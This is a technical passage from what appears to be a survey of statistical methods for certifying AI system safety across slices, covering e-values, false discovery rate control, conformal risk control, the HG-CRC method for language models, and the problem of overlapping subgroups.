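Another way to handle dependence is to replace p-values with e-values. An *e-value* for a slice is a nonnegative number computed from the test data whose average is at most 1 if the slice is unsafe. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet against the hypothesis that the slice is unsafe, like the capital in Spertus and colleagues' method for the average risk. A large e-value is therefore evidence of safety.

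The *e-BH procedure*, which Wang and Ramdas (2021) introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (kth largest e-value) ≥ K/α.

The procedure then certifies the k slices with the largest e-values. The guarantee, like the union bound, holds under any dependence between slices. Every certified slice has an e-value of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. Each false certificate adds 1/k to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the unsafe slices' e-values. There are at most K unsafe slices, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

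In the running example, the bet that stakes everything on seeing no failure turns 300 clean inputs into an e-value of 1/0.99^300 = 20.4. With 20 slices and α = 5%, the procedure requires k × e ≥ 400. All 20 slices pass because 20 × 20.4 = 408, and this requires no assumption about the dependence between them. The p-value correction that is valid under any dependence would have needed 426 inputs per slice.

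One failure still removes every certificate, since 19 × 20.4 is only 387. The failed slice also ends with an e-value of zero. A more cautious bet, designed for slices with a risk of 0.1%, would leave it with an e-value of 1.5 but would need 332 clean inputs per slice to certify all 20.

E-values also make it easy to add data. If the evidence for a slice is promising but too weak, testers can collect fresh inputs and multiply the new e-value by the old one. But e-values are often weaker than p-values, especially when testers convert them from existing p-values. Vovk and Wang give a family of conversions, κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, and even the best choice of κ turns a p-value of 0.049 into an e-value of only 2.5.

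*The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) addresses the problem of sublists by extending the definition so that a method can claim control of the false discovery rate for several lists at once.

### Flagging problems instead of certifying safety

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the false discovery rate only to flag groups that a model treats badly. To certify groups that it treats well, they require bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. They argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. Xi and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine, using family-wise error control for confirmatory claims and the false discovery rate for exploration.

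Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They formed 58 overlapping groups by race, sex and age (another passage in the paper gives 48). The audit aimed to flag groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated high-risk, was more than five percentage points above the average. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, it flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones.

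The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure provably works in large samples for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if each outcome is yes or no. The proof assumes the overall average is known, but the COMPAS audit had to estimate it. In simulations with census data, the false discovery rate stayed well below 10% even when the assumptions failed.

The argument about harm is persuasive for COMPAS, where a flag prompts a closer look at a group and a false flag mainly wastes an investigator's time. A certificate, by contrast, usually ends the investigation. Still, the harm depends more on what happens next than on whether the result is called a flag or a certificate. If a flag automatically cut a group off from a useful service, a false flag could also do serious harm.

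Recent work on language models mostly uses the false discovery rate to find things worth investigating. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) controls a "false flagging rate" across subgroups. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select documents a model may have trained on.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement rather than a statistical correction, between 40% and nearly 100% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. Testing the patterns on new queries and applying e-BH reduced the false share to around the 10%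 target, but the agents found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries.

Certifying slices with a correction that allows 10% of certificates to be wrong can be more lenient than testing each slice at 5% with no correction. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested whether ten properties of a question were associated with errors by Claude Haiku 4.5. Uncorrected tests at 5% selected four properties, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% selected six, because its threshold with six of ten selected was 6 × 0.10/10 = 6%. All six associations held up on a separate half of the questions. A developer who uses the same procedure at 10% to certify slices will also have a threshold above 5% whenever more than half of the slices pass.

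## Conformal and risk-controlling guarantees for groups

The methods so far measure the risk of a finished system. A developer can also use labelled data to make the system safer, for example by adjusting how confident a model must be before it answers. The data set aside for this are called the *calibration set* and must not be used in training. Several methods work this way, and they give two kinds of guarantee, which look similar for one slice but combine very differently across 20 slices.

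### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a *prediction set*, a list of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. With a 10% limit on sets that miss the true answer, it works as follows.

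1. Train a model on one part of the data, and choose a score that is high when an answer fits an input badly. For a classifier, this could be one minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. For each of the n calibration inputs, compute the score of the true answer.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 inputs, it is the 90th smallest.
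4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 others, its true answer's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces long lists. The data don't have to be independent, only *exchangeable*, which means every order of the inputs is equally likely.

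The 90% is a probability over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Each calibration set fixes a threshold with its own miss rate. With 99 independent calibration inputs and no tied scores, that rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points across calibration sets, and it is above 10% for 46% of them. A developer who calibrates once can't tell whether their threshold's miss rate is above 10%.

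A slightly stricter threshold fixes this. If the developer sets it at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 10%. This is the same exact binomial upper bound as before, which is just below 10% for four misses in 99 inputs.

### Conformal risk control

Some failures are matters of degree, such as the share of a tumour that a scan reader overlooks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer picks the least cautious setting at which

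(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

The extra 1 stands for the new input. Its loss is unknown, so the formula uses the largest possible loss. If the developer knew the actual loss, keeping the average over all n + 1 inputs within the limit would be enough, because the new input is equally likely to be any of them. Using the largest possible loss leads to a setting that is at least as cautious, and a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The expected loss on the new input is therefore at most the limit.

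As in split conformal prediction, the expectation is over both the calibration set and the new input. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut to 10%. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The share missed must have exceeded 10% in many of the divisions, although part of the spread comes from measuring it on only 781 images.

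An average limit takes much less data than a certificate. For a limit of 1%, the smallest failure-free sample that meets the average limit is 99 calibration inputs, compared with 299 for a certificate. With 300 inputs, a setting with two failures also meets the average limit, since the formula gives 3/301, just under 1%. The 95% upper bound on the risk at that setting is 2.1%.

If more caution can sometimes increase the loss, the guarantee fails, and the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when the developer chooses from a finite list of m settings, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most the order of √(ln(m)/n), where n is the number of calibration inputs. A developer can subtract their bound on this excess from the limit in advance, but with 100 settings it takes about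 32,000 calibration inputs to bring the bound down to one percentage point. With fewer inputs, subtracting the bound from a 1% limit gives a negative number.

### Limits that hold with probability 1 − δ

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee of the same form as a certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen setting has a true risk within the limit. The probability is no longer taken over the new input as well, because the risk is already an average over new inputs.

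The developer starts at the most cautious setting and gradually loosens it, computing an upper bound on the risk at each setting. The developer stops before the first setting whose bound is over the limit. Bates and colleagues assume that the risk never falls as the settings become looser. As in Basu's fixed-order tests of confidence thresholds, the developer can end up with an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting passes the test, so no correction for the number of settings is needed. For pass-or-fail losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound.

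*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption about how the risk changes. It computes a p-value for the hypothesis that each setting's risk is over the limit, then applies any method that controls the family-wise error rate. This gives a list of settings that, with probability at least 1 − δ, are all within the limit. The developer can then pick whichever works best, even by looking at the same data again.

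Dividing δ among all the settings works but wastes data, because neighbouring settings give nearly the same results. Testing in a fixed order until the first failure avoids the division. If nobody knows in advance where the good settings are, the developer can start from several points in the order and divide δ among only those points. The developer can also require every slice to meet its own limit at a given setting. By Berger's argument, this needs no further correction for the number of slices.

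| Method | What is random | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Calibration set and new input | The set misses the true answer with probability at most the limit |
| Conformal risk control | Calibration set and new input | The expected loss is at most the limit |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Calibration set | With probability 1 − δ, the chosen setting's risk is within the limit |
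| Learn then Test | Calibration set | With probability 1 − δ, every listed setting's risk is within the limit |

### Why average limits do not combine

Suppose a calibration procedure gives a slice a true risk of 0% with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.1. The average risk is 1%, so the procedure meets an average limit of 1%. If a developer applies it independently to 20 slices, the probability that at least one has a risk of 10% is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

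If each slice's limit holds with probability 1 − δ/20, the developer can claim that all 20 slices are within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit on average risk has no δ to divide, so the developer can only lower the limit itself and apply Markov's inequality. If a slice's risk averages at most a, it exceeds 1% with probability at most a/1%. Reducing that probability to 0.25% per slice would require an average limit of 0.0025%. Conformal risk control would then need 39,999 failure-free inputs in each slice, compared with 597 for the exact bound under Bonferroni.

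Real procedures are less erratic than the one in this example, but they have the same problem. If a developer runs split conformal prediction separately in 20 slices, with 99 calibration inputs in each and a 10% limit on the miss rate, the probability that all 20 true miss rates are within the limit is about four in a million.

If the expected risk of every slice is at most 1%, so is the expected risk under any fixed mix of slices. *Conformal Risk Control* also contains a method for controlling many risks at once, in which the developer computes a threshold for each risk and uses the most cautious one. This keeps the expected value of every risk within its limit, with no correction for the number of risks. But on any given calibration set, the worst slice can still exceed its limit. The guarantee is therefore enough for an operator who recalibrates every week and cares about the long-run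 number of failures, but not for a regulator who has to approve one calibrated system for all 20 slices.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use e-values to improve any valid conformal risk control method, but the guarantee is still a bound on the expected loss.

### Separate calibration for each group

A single threshold for all inputs can meet the limit on average but miss it within some group. The simplest remedy is to set a threshold for each group using only that group's calibration inputs, which is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that this method meets the limit within every group, again on average over calibration sets.

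A group needs at least nine calibration inputs for a usable threshold at a 10% limit, and at least 99 at a 1% limit. With fewer, the method returns every possible answer, so its results for small groups can be uninformative. To claim that all groups are within the limit at once, the developer must also divide δ among them and use the stricter thresholds that hold with high probability.

A guarantee for every individual input would be better still, because nobody would have to define groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without further assumptions when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs. Any method that gives every input a 90% chance of a set that contains the correct answer, whatever the source of the data, must include each conceivable answer at least 90% of the time. It does no better than a method that ignores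 the data and returns all possible answers nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. If the answer is a number, the set has infinite length at least 90% of the time.

To see why, take any input x and any absurd answer y. Imagine a second world identical to ours except that, very rarely, exactly x occurs with y as its correct answer. A finite calibration set will almost never contain this case, so the method can't distinguish the two worlds. In the second world, it must include y in its prediction set for x with a probability of 90%, so it must do the same in ours. This holds for every x and y, even if the real data are smooth and well behaved.

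Few written prompts recur word for word, so testers face the same difficulty in practice even though prompts aren't continuous. They can either assume that similar inputs have similar risks or settle for a finite number of groups, each with enough data.

### Calibrating on the worst stage

When a single input must succeed at several stages, the developer can add up the stages' miss rates to bound the chance that any stage fails, as with the robot that crosses 20 regions. An average guarantee for each stage is enough, because the bound concerns misses on one new input. The sum can overstate the risk when the stages tend to fail together.

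*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the sum by calibrating all the stages together. The developer runs the whole pipeline on each calibration example, scores every stage and keeps only the highest score. Split conformal prediction on these maxima gives one threshold for all the stages. Every stage of a new example is within the threshold exactly when its highest score is, so the joint claim holds with the full 90% probability. An example on which three stages fail together counts once instead of three times.

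The proof is short and correct, but the experiment offers little support for the method. Kotte tested a three-stage pipeline that finds names in news sentences, links them to a knowledge base and assigns each a type. At a 90% target, all three stages were within their thresholds in 86.5% of sentences with separate calibration, 93.4% with Bonferroni and 96.4% with the maximum. The maximum method should be less conservative than Bonferroni, so landing further above the target is not an advantage. At an 80% target, it reached only 76.6%, below the guaranteed level.

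A bigger problem is that the scores measure the model's confidence in its own top prediction, whereas the theory requires the score of the true answer. If the pipeline gets a sentence wrong with high confidence, that sentence still counts as a success, so none of these percentages measures how often the output was correct.

The method also can't replace Bonferroni when developers test each slice on different inputs, as they do with languages, because no input then has a score in every slice. It would suit Geng and colleagues' racing car, because each run passes through every region of the track. The developer would first have to use separate data to put the regions' errors on a common scale, or the region with the largest errors would set the threshold for all of them.

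### A hierarchy of groups for language models

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, from July 2026, uses the union bound to combine separate thresholds. Its method, HG-CRC, lets a model answer a multiple-choice question only if it is confident enough, and the risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. Despite the name, the method is meant to keep this risk at or below 10% with probability 1 − δ, where δ = 5%.

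1. Arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below that, and easy, medium and hard questions within each subject. Remove any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions.
2. Divide δ equally among the groups in the tree.
3. Starting with the most specific groups, try 100 confidence thresholds in each. Keep the most permissive one for which the exact upper bound on the error rate is at most 10%. If there is none, the group gets no certificate.
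4. Before calibrating a broader group, take out the calibration questions that the groups below it already answer.
5. Send each new question to its most specific group first. If that group has no certificate or the model isn't confident enough for its threshold, try the next broader group. If even the top of the tree rejects the question, leave it unanswered.

The fourth step matters because a broader group's threshold applies only to questions that the narrower groups' thresholds rejected. Suppose a threshold for all science questions would let the model answer 1,000 calibration questions with 80 errors, or 8%. If the narrower groups' thresholds already let it answer 700 of these with 14 errors, the other 300 contain 66 errors, a rate of 22%. A threshold calibrated on all 1,000 would look safe, but in use it would apply only to those 300.

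Removing questions creates a statistical problem, because the same data are then used to choose which questions remain and to test whether those are safe. The paper's formal guarantee is for a variant that uses a separate part of the calibration set for each level of the tree. The main experiments used the other variant, which reuses all the data. Its guarantee is weaker because it includes an extra error term, which was below 1% on average but reached 34% in the worst case on the smaller benchmark. In a comparison on that benchmark, the share of questions answered was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower when the data were split.

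Even the formal guarantee has a gap, because HG-CRC tests 100 thresholds and accepts the most permissive one that passes, even if stricter ones fail. This creates many chances to accept an unsafe threshold, and neither the argument of Bates and colleagues nor *Learn then Test* covers this rule. The harm may be small because neighbouring thresholds give similar results, but the proof contains only an assertion that the choice makes no difference. Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* how to close the gap by testing thresholds from strict to permissive, starting where the model answers at least 20 calibration examples and stopping at the first failure.

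Sending rejected questions to a broader group also weakens what the certificates mean. Each certificate covers the questions that a group's threshold accepts, which may come from several narrower groups. If hard questions have no certificate of their own, they go to the broader group, whose 10% error rate could be an average of 5% on medium questions and 30% on hard ones. A developer who wants a guarantee for hard questions should leave them unanswered instead of sending them to the broader group.

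### What the hierarchy costs

The researchers tested three small open models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. In each of 500 trials, they used a random half of the questions for calibration and the other half for testing. Their version of ARC has only one subject, so the relevant groups are the three difficulty levels.

| Model | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, HG-CRC | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, HG-CRC | Trials over 10%, one threshold | Trials over 10%, HG-CRC |
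|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

A single threshold exceeded the limit in 9–11% of trials, about twice the allowed 5%. The paper attributes this to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a loose bound would produce fewer violations. Measurement error is a better explanation. The test half is no larger than the calibration half, so its error rate is just as noisy, and a rough calculation suggests that a valid 95% guarantee would appear to fail in about 12% of such trials.

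HG-CRC reduced violations, but it also left about half the questions unanswered for the two better models. To separate these effects, the researchers compared it with a single threshold set to answer exactly as many questions. The worst difficulty group exceeded the limit about equally often under both methods (for Qwen, in 1.0% of trials with each), so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. HG-CRC still has the advantage of finding a safe level of caution automatically, whereas the single threshold had to be set using HG-CRC's results.

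Some unanswered questions are unavoidable. Kotte's paper on certifying language models gives the minimum. If a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, it must leave at least

(μ − limit) / (1 − limit)

of them unanswered, even if it knows exactly which answers are wrong. Llama gets 17.6% of the ARC questions wrong when it answers them all, so its minimum is 8.4%. Under HG-CRC, it left 52.5% unanswered. Nearly all of this cost comes from imperfect confidence scores, limited data and the division into groups.

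On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with many subjects, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time and answered almost nothing. Llama answered 2.7% of the questions under HG-CRC, and its worst group was still over the limit by 1.4 percentage points on average. The union bound made a visible difference here, unlike on ARC. Removing it raised the share of trials with a violation from 0.6% to 14.0%, though the model answered at most 1.8% of questions in that setting.

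A system makes no errors on a group if it never answers that group's questions, so a limit on errors does not show how well the system serves each group. The paper's measure of the worst group excludes any group that the system refuses entirely. Developers should therefore publish the share of questions answered in each group next to that group's certificate.

### Changed mixes and changed prompts

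The strongest evidence for separate thresholds comes from a test in which the mix of question difficulty changed after calibration. The researchers calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions. A single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for each difficulty level exceeded it in no trials for Qwen or Llama and in 11% for Gemma. These thresholds used neither HG-CRC's tree nor its division of δ, so the result supports separate calibration in general more than HG-CRC in particular.

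The test was biased because the researchers defined hard questions as those on which the model was least confident, and also used its confidence to determine which questions it answered. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence, the single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials, and the separate thresholds failed in 2–7%.

Randomly flipping 5% of the calibration labels made Qwen's single threshold stricter. The share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, with no violations. Most of the model's answers were right, so most flips marked a correct answer as wrong. A grader that overlooks real failures would instead make the threshold too permissive.

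A new prompt can invalidate a threshold even when the questions stay the same. The researchers calibrated Qwen with a standard prompt, then kept the same threshold when they switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

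For the other two models, the same change made the old threshold too strict. Llama's error rate fell to 4.3%, and recalibration allowed it to answer 64.0% of the questions instead of 52.5%. A developer can't predict from one model whether a new prompt will make another model's threshold unsafe or too strict, so each model needs to be recalibrated after every prompt change.

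## Slices that overlap

Suppose two slices, such as requests in Yoruba and requests about drug doses, contain 10,000 inputs each and share 100. If the system fails on all 100 shared inputs and no others, the risk is 1% in each slice but 100% in the intersection. Certificates at 1% for both slices would be true, but they would give no useful bound on the risk for a Yoruba speaker asking about a drug dose.

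If a share s of slice A's inputs also lies in slice B, failures in the intersection add s × r_AB to slice A's risk. The risk in the intersection is therefore limited only by

r_AB ≤ r_A / s.

With s = 1% and a risk of 1%, this limit is 100%. If the intersection made up half of slice A, the limit would be 2%. Separate tests of the two slices provide little evidence about a small intersection. With 300 inputs from each slice, about six fall in the intersection, and six clean results give an upper bound of 39% on the risk there. A developer who cares about the intersection has to treat it as a separate slice and collect data for it.

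### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Men, women, black people and white people each get positive results half the time, so the classifier looks fair on all four groups. Yet it gives a positive result to every black man and no black women.

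Testing every pair of attributes doesn't remove the problem, because failures can depend on three or more attributes together. With three independent yes-or-no attributes that each split the traffic evenly, a system could fail only on inputs with an odd number of yeses, and every slice defined by one or two attributes would have the same risk. With ten such attributes, the system could fail on every input with one particular combination of all ten, yet this would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk of any slice defined by a single attribute.

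Developers can produce such patterns unintentionally. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same researchers trained classifiers on four datasets about crime, law students, school performance and income. Classifiers with similar false positive rates across groups defined by one attribute often had substantial disparities in finer subgroups. The study multiplies each disparity by the group's share of the data, so a 50-percentage-point gap in a group with 1% of the relevant people counts the same as a one-point gap in half of them. This measure finds large patterns of unfairness but could miss the 100 inputs in the opening example.

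No test can protect every conceivable subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier fails completely on the group of people it misclassifies. Testers therefore have to limit the claim to a stated family of slices, such as all combinations of two attributes. (Slices found by searching the results need a further correction.)

### Averages need a partition

Overlap also breaks the rule that the overall risk can't exceed the risk of the worst slice. Suppose slices A and B each receive 60% of the traffic, with 20% of the traffic in both. The system fails on 3% of the inputs that belong to only one slice and never fails in the intersection. Each slice then has a risk of 2%, but the overall risk is 80% × 3% = 2.4%. Averaging the two slices' risks gives 2%, which is too low because it counts the safe intersection twice.

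Multiplying each risk by its slice's full 60% share and adding the results gives 2.4%, which is correct here. When the slices cover all the traffic, this sum is never too low, because it includes every failure at least once. It is too high whenever the system fails in the intersection. If the risk were 3% everywhere, the sum would be 3.6% instead of 3%.

To calculate the average exactly, the developer can divide the inputs into three parts that don't overlap: those only in A, those only in B and those in both. This quickly becomes impractical, since 20 overlapping slices can create more than a million parts. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) suggests a more practical method: adding the set of all inputs as one more group with its own guarantee.

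### What overlap does to the union bound

When slices overlap, testers can count the same input toward several of them. Ten yes-or-no attributes that each split the traffic evenly define 20 slices, and a random sample of 600 inputs gives about 300 in each. Testing the slices separately with 300 inputs each would take 6,000 inputs. But the 20 upper bounds from the shared sample depend on the same data, so they may tend to be too low at the same time.

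The union bound stays valid under this dependence, but it can waste much of the error allowance. Suppose each of the 20 bounds is too low with probability 0.25%, as under Bonferroni with δ = 5%:

| How the bounds go wrong | Probability that at least one is too low |
|---|---|
| Always together, as for identical slices | 0.25% |
| Independently | 4.88% |
| Never together | 5% |

If all 20 slices were identical, the developer could give each one the full 5% allowance, lowering each slice's upper bound after 300 clean inputs from 1.98% to 0.99%. Overlap can therefore reduce the bound in the running example by at most about half.

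### A bootstrap for all groups at once

Cherian and Candès estimate how much the groups vary together by resampling the test data, a technique called the bootstrap.

1. Draw one test set of n inputs and compute the observed failure rate in every group.
2. Draw n inputs from this test set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Recompute every group's failure rate.
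3. For each group, take the amount by which the new rate falls below the observed one. Multiply it by the group's share of the original test set and by its share of the new sample. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and let t be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. Each group's upper bound is its observed failure rate plus t divided by the square of its share of the test set.

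The resampled data differ from the test set in roughly the way the test set differs from the whole population. An input that appears twice in a new sample counts twice in every group it belongs to, so the deviations of overlapping groups are correlated. The largest deviation therefore tends to be smaller than for the same number of independent groups.

The multiplication in step 3 stops tiny groups, whose failure rates vary widely, from dominating the maximum. But it also makes their bounds very loose. A group with 1% of the data gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 10%, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would be about three times as wide. Cherian and Candès therefore divide each deviation by the group's share to the power 3/2, then multiply by the same number in step 5. This makes the margin proportional to the inverse square root of the share.

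If a group's share of the data is below a chosen floor, such as 1%, the rescaling uses the floor instead. Groups below the floor still get very wide margins, and the largest groups get somewhat wider ones than before.

Cherian and Candès tried the rescaled method on simulated prediction intervals that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The input was a number between 0 and 5, and the groups were all 1,275 ranges whose endpoints are multiples of 0.1. With 4,000 test points, they could state with 95% confidence that the prediction intervals contain the answer at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

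This guarantee is asymptotic: the true confidence approaches the stated level as the test set grows. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations with a stated confidence of 90%, all the rescaled bounds held simultaneously in 81% of trials with 200 test points and 88% with 1,600. The error rate at 200 points was therefore 19%, almost twice the 10% allowed, although Cherian and Candès describe the gap at small sample sizes as minimal.

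The method does not work when the test shows no failures. In the running example, every resample of the data also has no failures, so t is zero and the method would give every slice an upper bound of 0%. The theorem excludes this case by requiring some variation in the results.

### A simpler bound for clean data

When there are no failures, the bound on the average risk also limits the risk of every large slice. A slice with a share q of the traffic contributes q times its risk to the average R, so its risk is at most R/q. The pooled bound of 0.05%, from 6,000 random inputs with no failures, therefore means that every slice with at least 5% of the traffic has a risk of at most 1%, whether or not the slices overlap.

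This one statement can cover thousands of slices. If ten independent yes-or-no attributes each split the traffic evenly, any slice defined by the values of four attributes has 6.25% of the traffic. The developer can certify all 4,520 slices defined by one to four attributes at 1% without correcting for their number, because only the statement about R can be wrong.

The bound is much weaker for small slices, reaching 50% for a slice with 0.1% of the traffic. Any failure also raises the bound for every slice, even if it occurred in a different one. For example, one failure among the 6,000 inputs raises the bound to about 1.6% for a slice with 5% of the traffic.

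### How much the correction can save

In *ATHOS*, Wang (2026) measured how much it helps to account for overlap in a clinical trial of HIV treatments. The main comparison had 1,054 patients, who took either one drug or that drug plus a second. Wang formed subgroups from eleven characteristics, such as age and previous treatment, and from every pair of them. Removing groups with fewer than 50 members and merging duplicates left 221. Wang aimed to find the subgroups in which the second drug helped, with at most a 2.5% chance of making any false claim.

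Two subgroups' results tend to vary together in proportion to

shared members / √(size of A × size of B).

This correlation averaged 0.27 in the trial but is only 0.01 for the two slices in the opening example. A small intersection can therefore hide a serious problem while offering almost no statistical saving.

Holm's procedure requires an estimated benefit of 3.69 standard errors at its first step. Accounting for the overlap lowers this to 3.48, the value for about 100 independent tests. For tests with no failures, a 1% limit on the failure rate and δ = 5%, correcting for 100 tests instead of 221 would cut the inputs needed per slice from 836 to 757. Testers can estimate this reduction before they grade any outputs, because the formula uses only which inputs belong to each slice.

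Like Holm's procedure, ATHOS works down from the strongest result. At each step, it sets the requirement in two ways and confirms a subgroup's benefit only if the result meets both versions.

One method for overlapping subgroups repeatedly reshuffles which patients got which treatment while keeping their outcomes fixed. This gives an exact test of whether treatment changed anyone's outcome in a subgroup. But if the treatment helps some patients and harms others, with no average benefit, reshuffling alone can produce too many false claims of benefit when the treatment groups are unequal in size. Another method, a bootstrap, gives each patient one random weight and uses it in every subgroup that includes that patient. It tests the average benefit, but its guarantee is approximate, improving as the number of patients grows.

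ATHOS confirmed a benefit in 188 of the 221 subgroups, compared with 179 for Holm's procedure. In a second comparison, where the added drug had a smaller effect, ATHOS confirmed a benefit in 73 of 223 subgroups, compared with 62 for Holm's procedure. The real trial can't show whether the extra confirmations are correct, but Wang's simulations suggest that ATHOS does detect more true benefits when subgroups overlap heavily. With 50 strongly overlapping subgroups, ATHOS found the one with a planted benefit 50% of the time, and Holm's procedure found it 33% of the time. When the characteristics that defined the subgroups were independent, the figures were 36% and 35%.

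An AI developer could use ATHOS to compare two versions of a system if a random draw decides which version handles each input. ATHOS can't bound the failure rate of a single system, because there is no random assignment to reshuffle. That would leave only the bootstrap, which can be very unreliable in small groups. In simulated trials with 200 patients, 1,497 subgroups and no treatment effect, Wang's bootstrap alone produced false claims 40% of the time, although the allowed rate was 2.5%. ATHOS produced them 2.6% of the time.

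For pass-or-fail results, Holm's procedure with exact p-values avoids this problem. It made 22–51% fewer correct confirmations than ATHOS in Wang's simulations with 2,000 patients, but for a safety certificate, fewer correct confirmations are usually better than an unreliable error rate. The bootstrap is more useful when every group is large and the test contains many failures.

Intersections of slices are often too small to support firm conclusions. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 overlapping patient groups, using a bootstrap that resampled whole patients. Each group received a score that combined the models' disagreement with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but there were too few of them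 for a firm conclusion. Heart patients of all ages scored lower, at 0.193, but were the only group with both a statistically clear result and enough data.

### Conformal thresholds for overlapping groups

Mondrian conformal prediction gives each group its own threshold, so it is unclear which threshold to use for an input that belongs to several groups. HG-CRC can start with the most specific group because its groups are nested. For other overlaps, an older method uses the most cautious threshold among the input's groups. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, note that this produces larger prediction sets than necessary. They instead build each input's threshold by addition:

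threshold(x) = starting value + the adjustments for all groups that contain x.

*Quantile regression* sets the adjustments by minimizing a total penalty. For a 10% limit on missed answers, each calibration score above its threshold adds 0.9 times the excess, and each score below adds 0.1 times the shortfall. At the minimum, a small change to one group's adjustment can't lower the total, so 0.9 × (number above) = 0.1 × (number below) within that group, which puts 10% of its scores above their thresholds. This holds for every group at once, even though the groups share inputs.

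Jung and colleagues prove that, when there is enough data, the miss rate on new inputs is close to, but not exactly, 10% in every group, with high probability over the calibration set. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found in simulations that this method missed too many answers when the number of groups was 5–10% of the number of calibration inputs.

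Gibbs and colleagues correct this by including the new input in the regression. They try each possible answer in turn, add its score to the calibration scores and refit the thresholds. The answer goes into the prediction set if its score is at most the new input's fitted threshold. Because the regression treats the new input exactly like the calibration inputs, each listed group has at least a 90% chance of a set with the true answer, whatever the sample size. For continuous scores, the chance is at most

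90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of inputs).

With 20 groups, 6,000 calibration inputs and a group that has 5% of the traffic, this upper limit is 96.7%.

The 90% is again an average over calibration sets. Jung and colleagues' guarantee applies to the particular system that was calibrated, but it allows an error that shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows.

For graded losses, Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each group separately and return every answer that passes at least one group's threshold. This keeps the expected loss within the limit in every group, but it can be more cautious than necessary. Their second method calibrates the combined prediction sets directly, using the strictest cutoff that any group needs. Neither method always gives smaller sets than the other.

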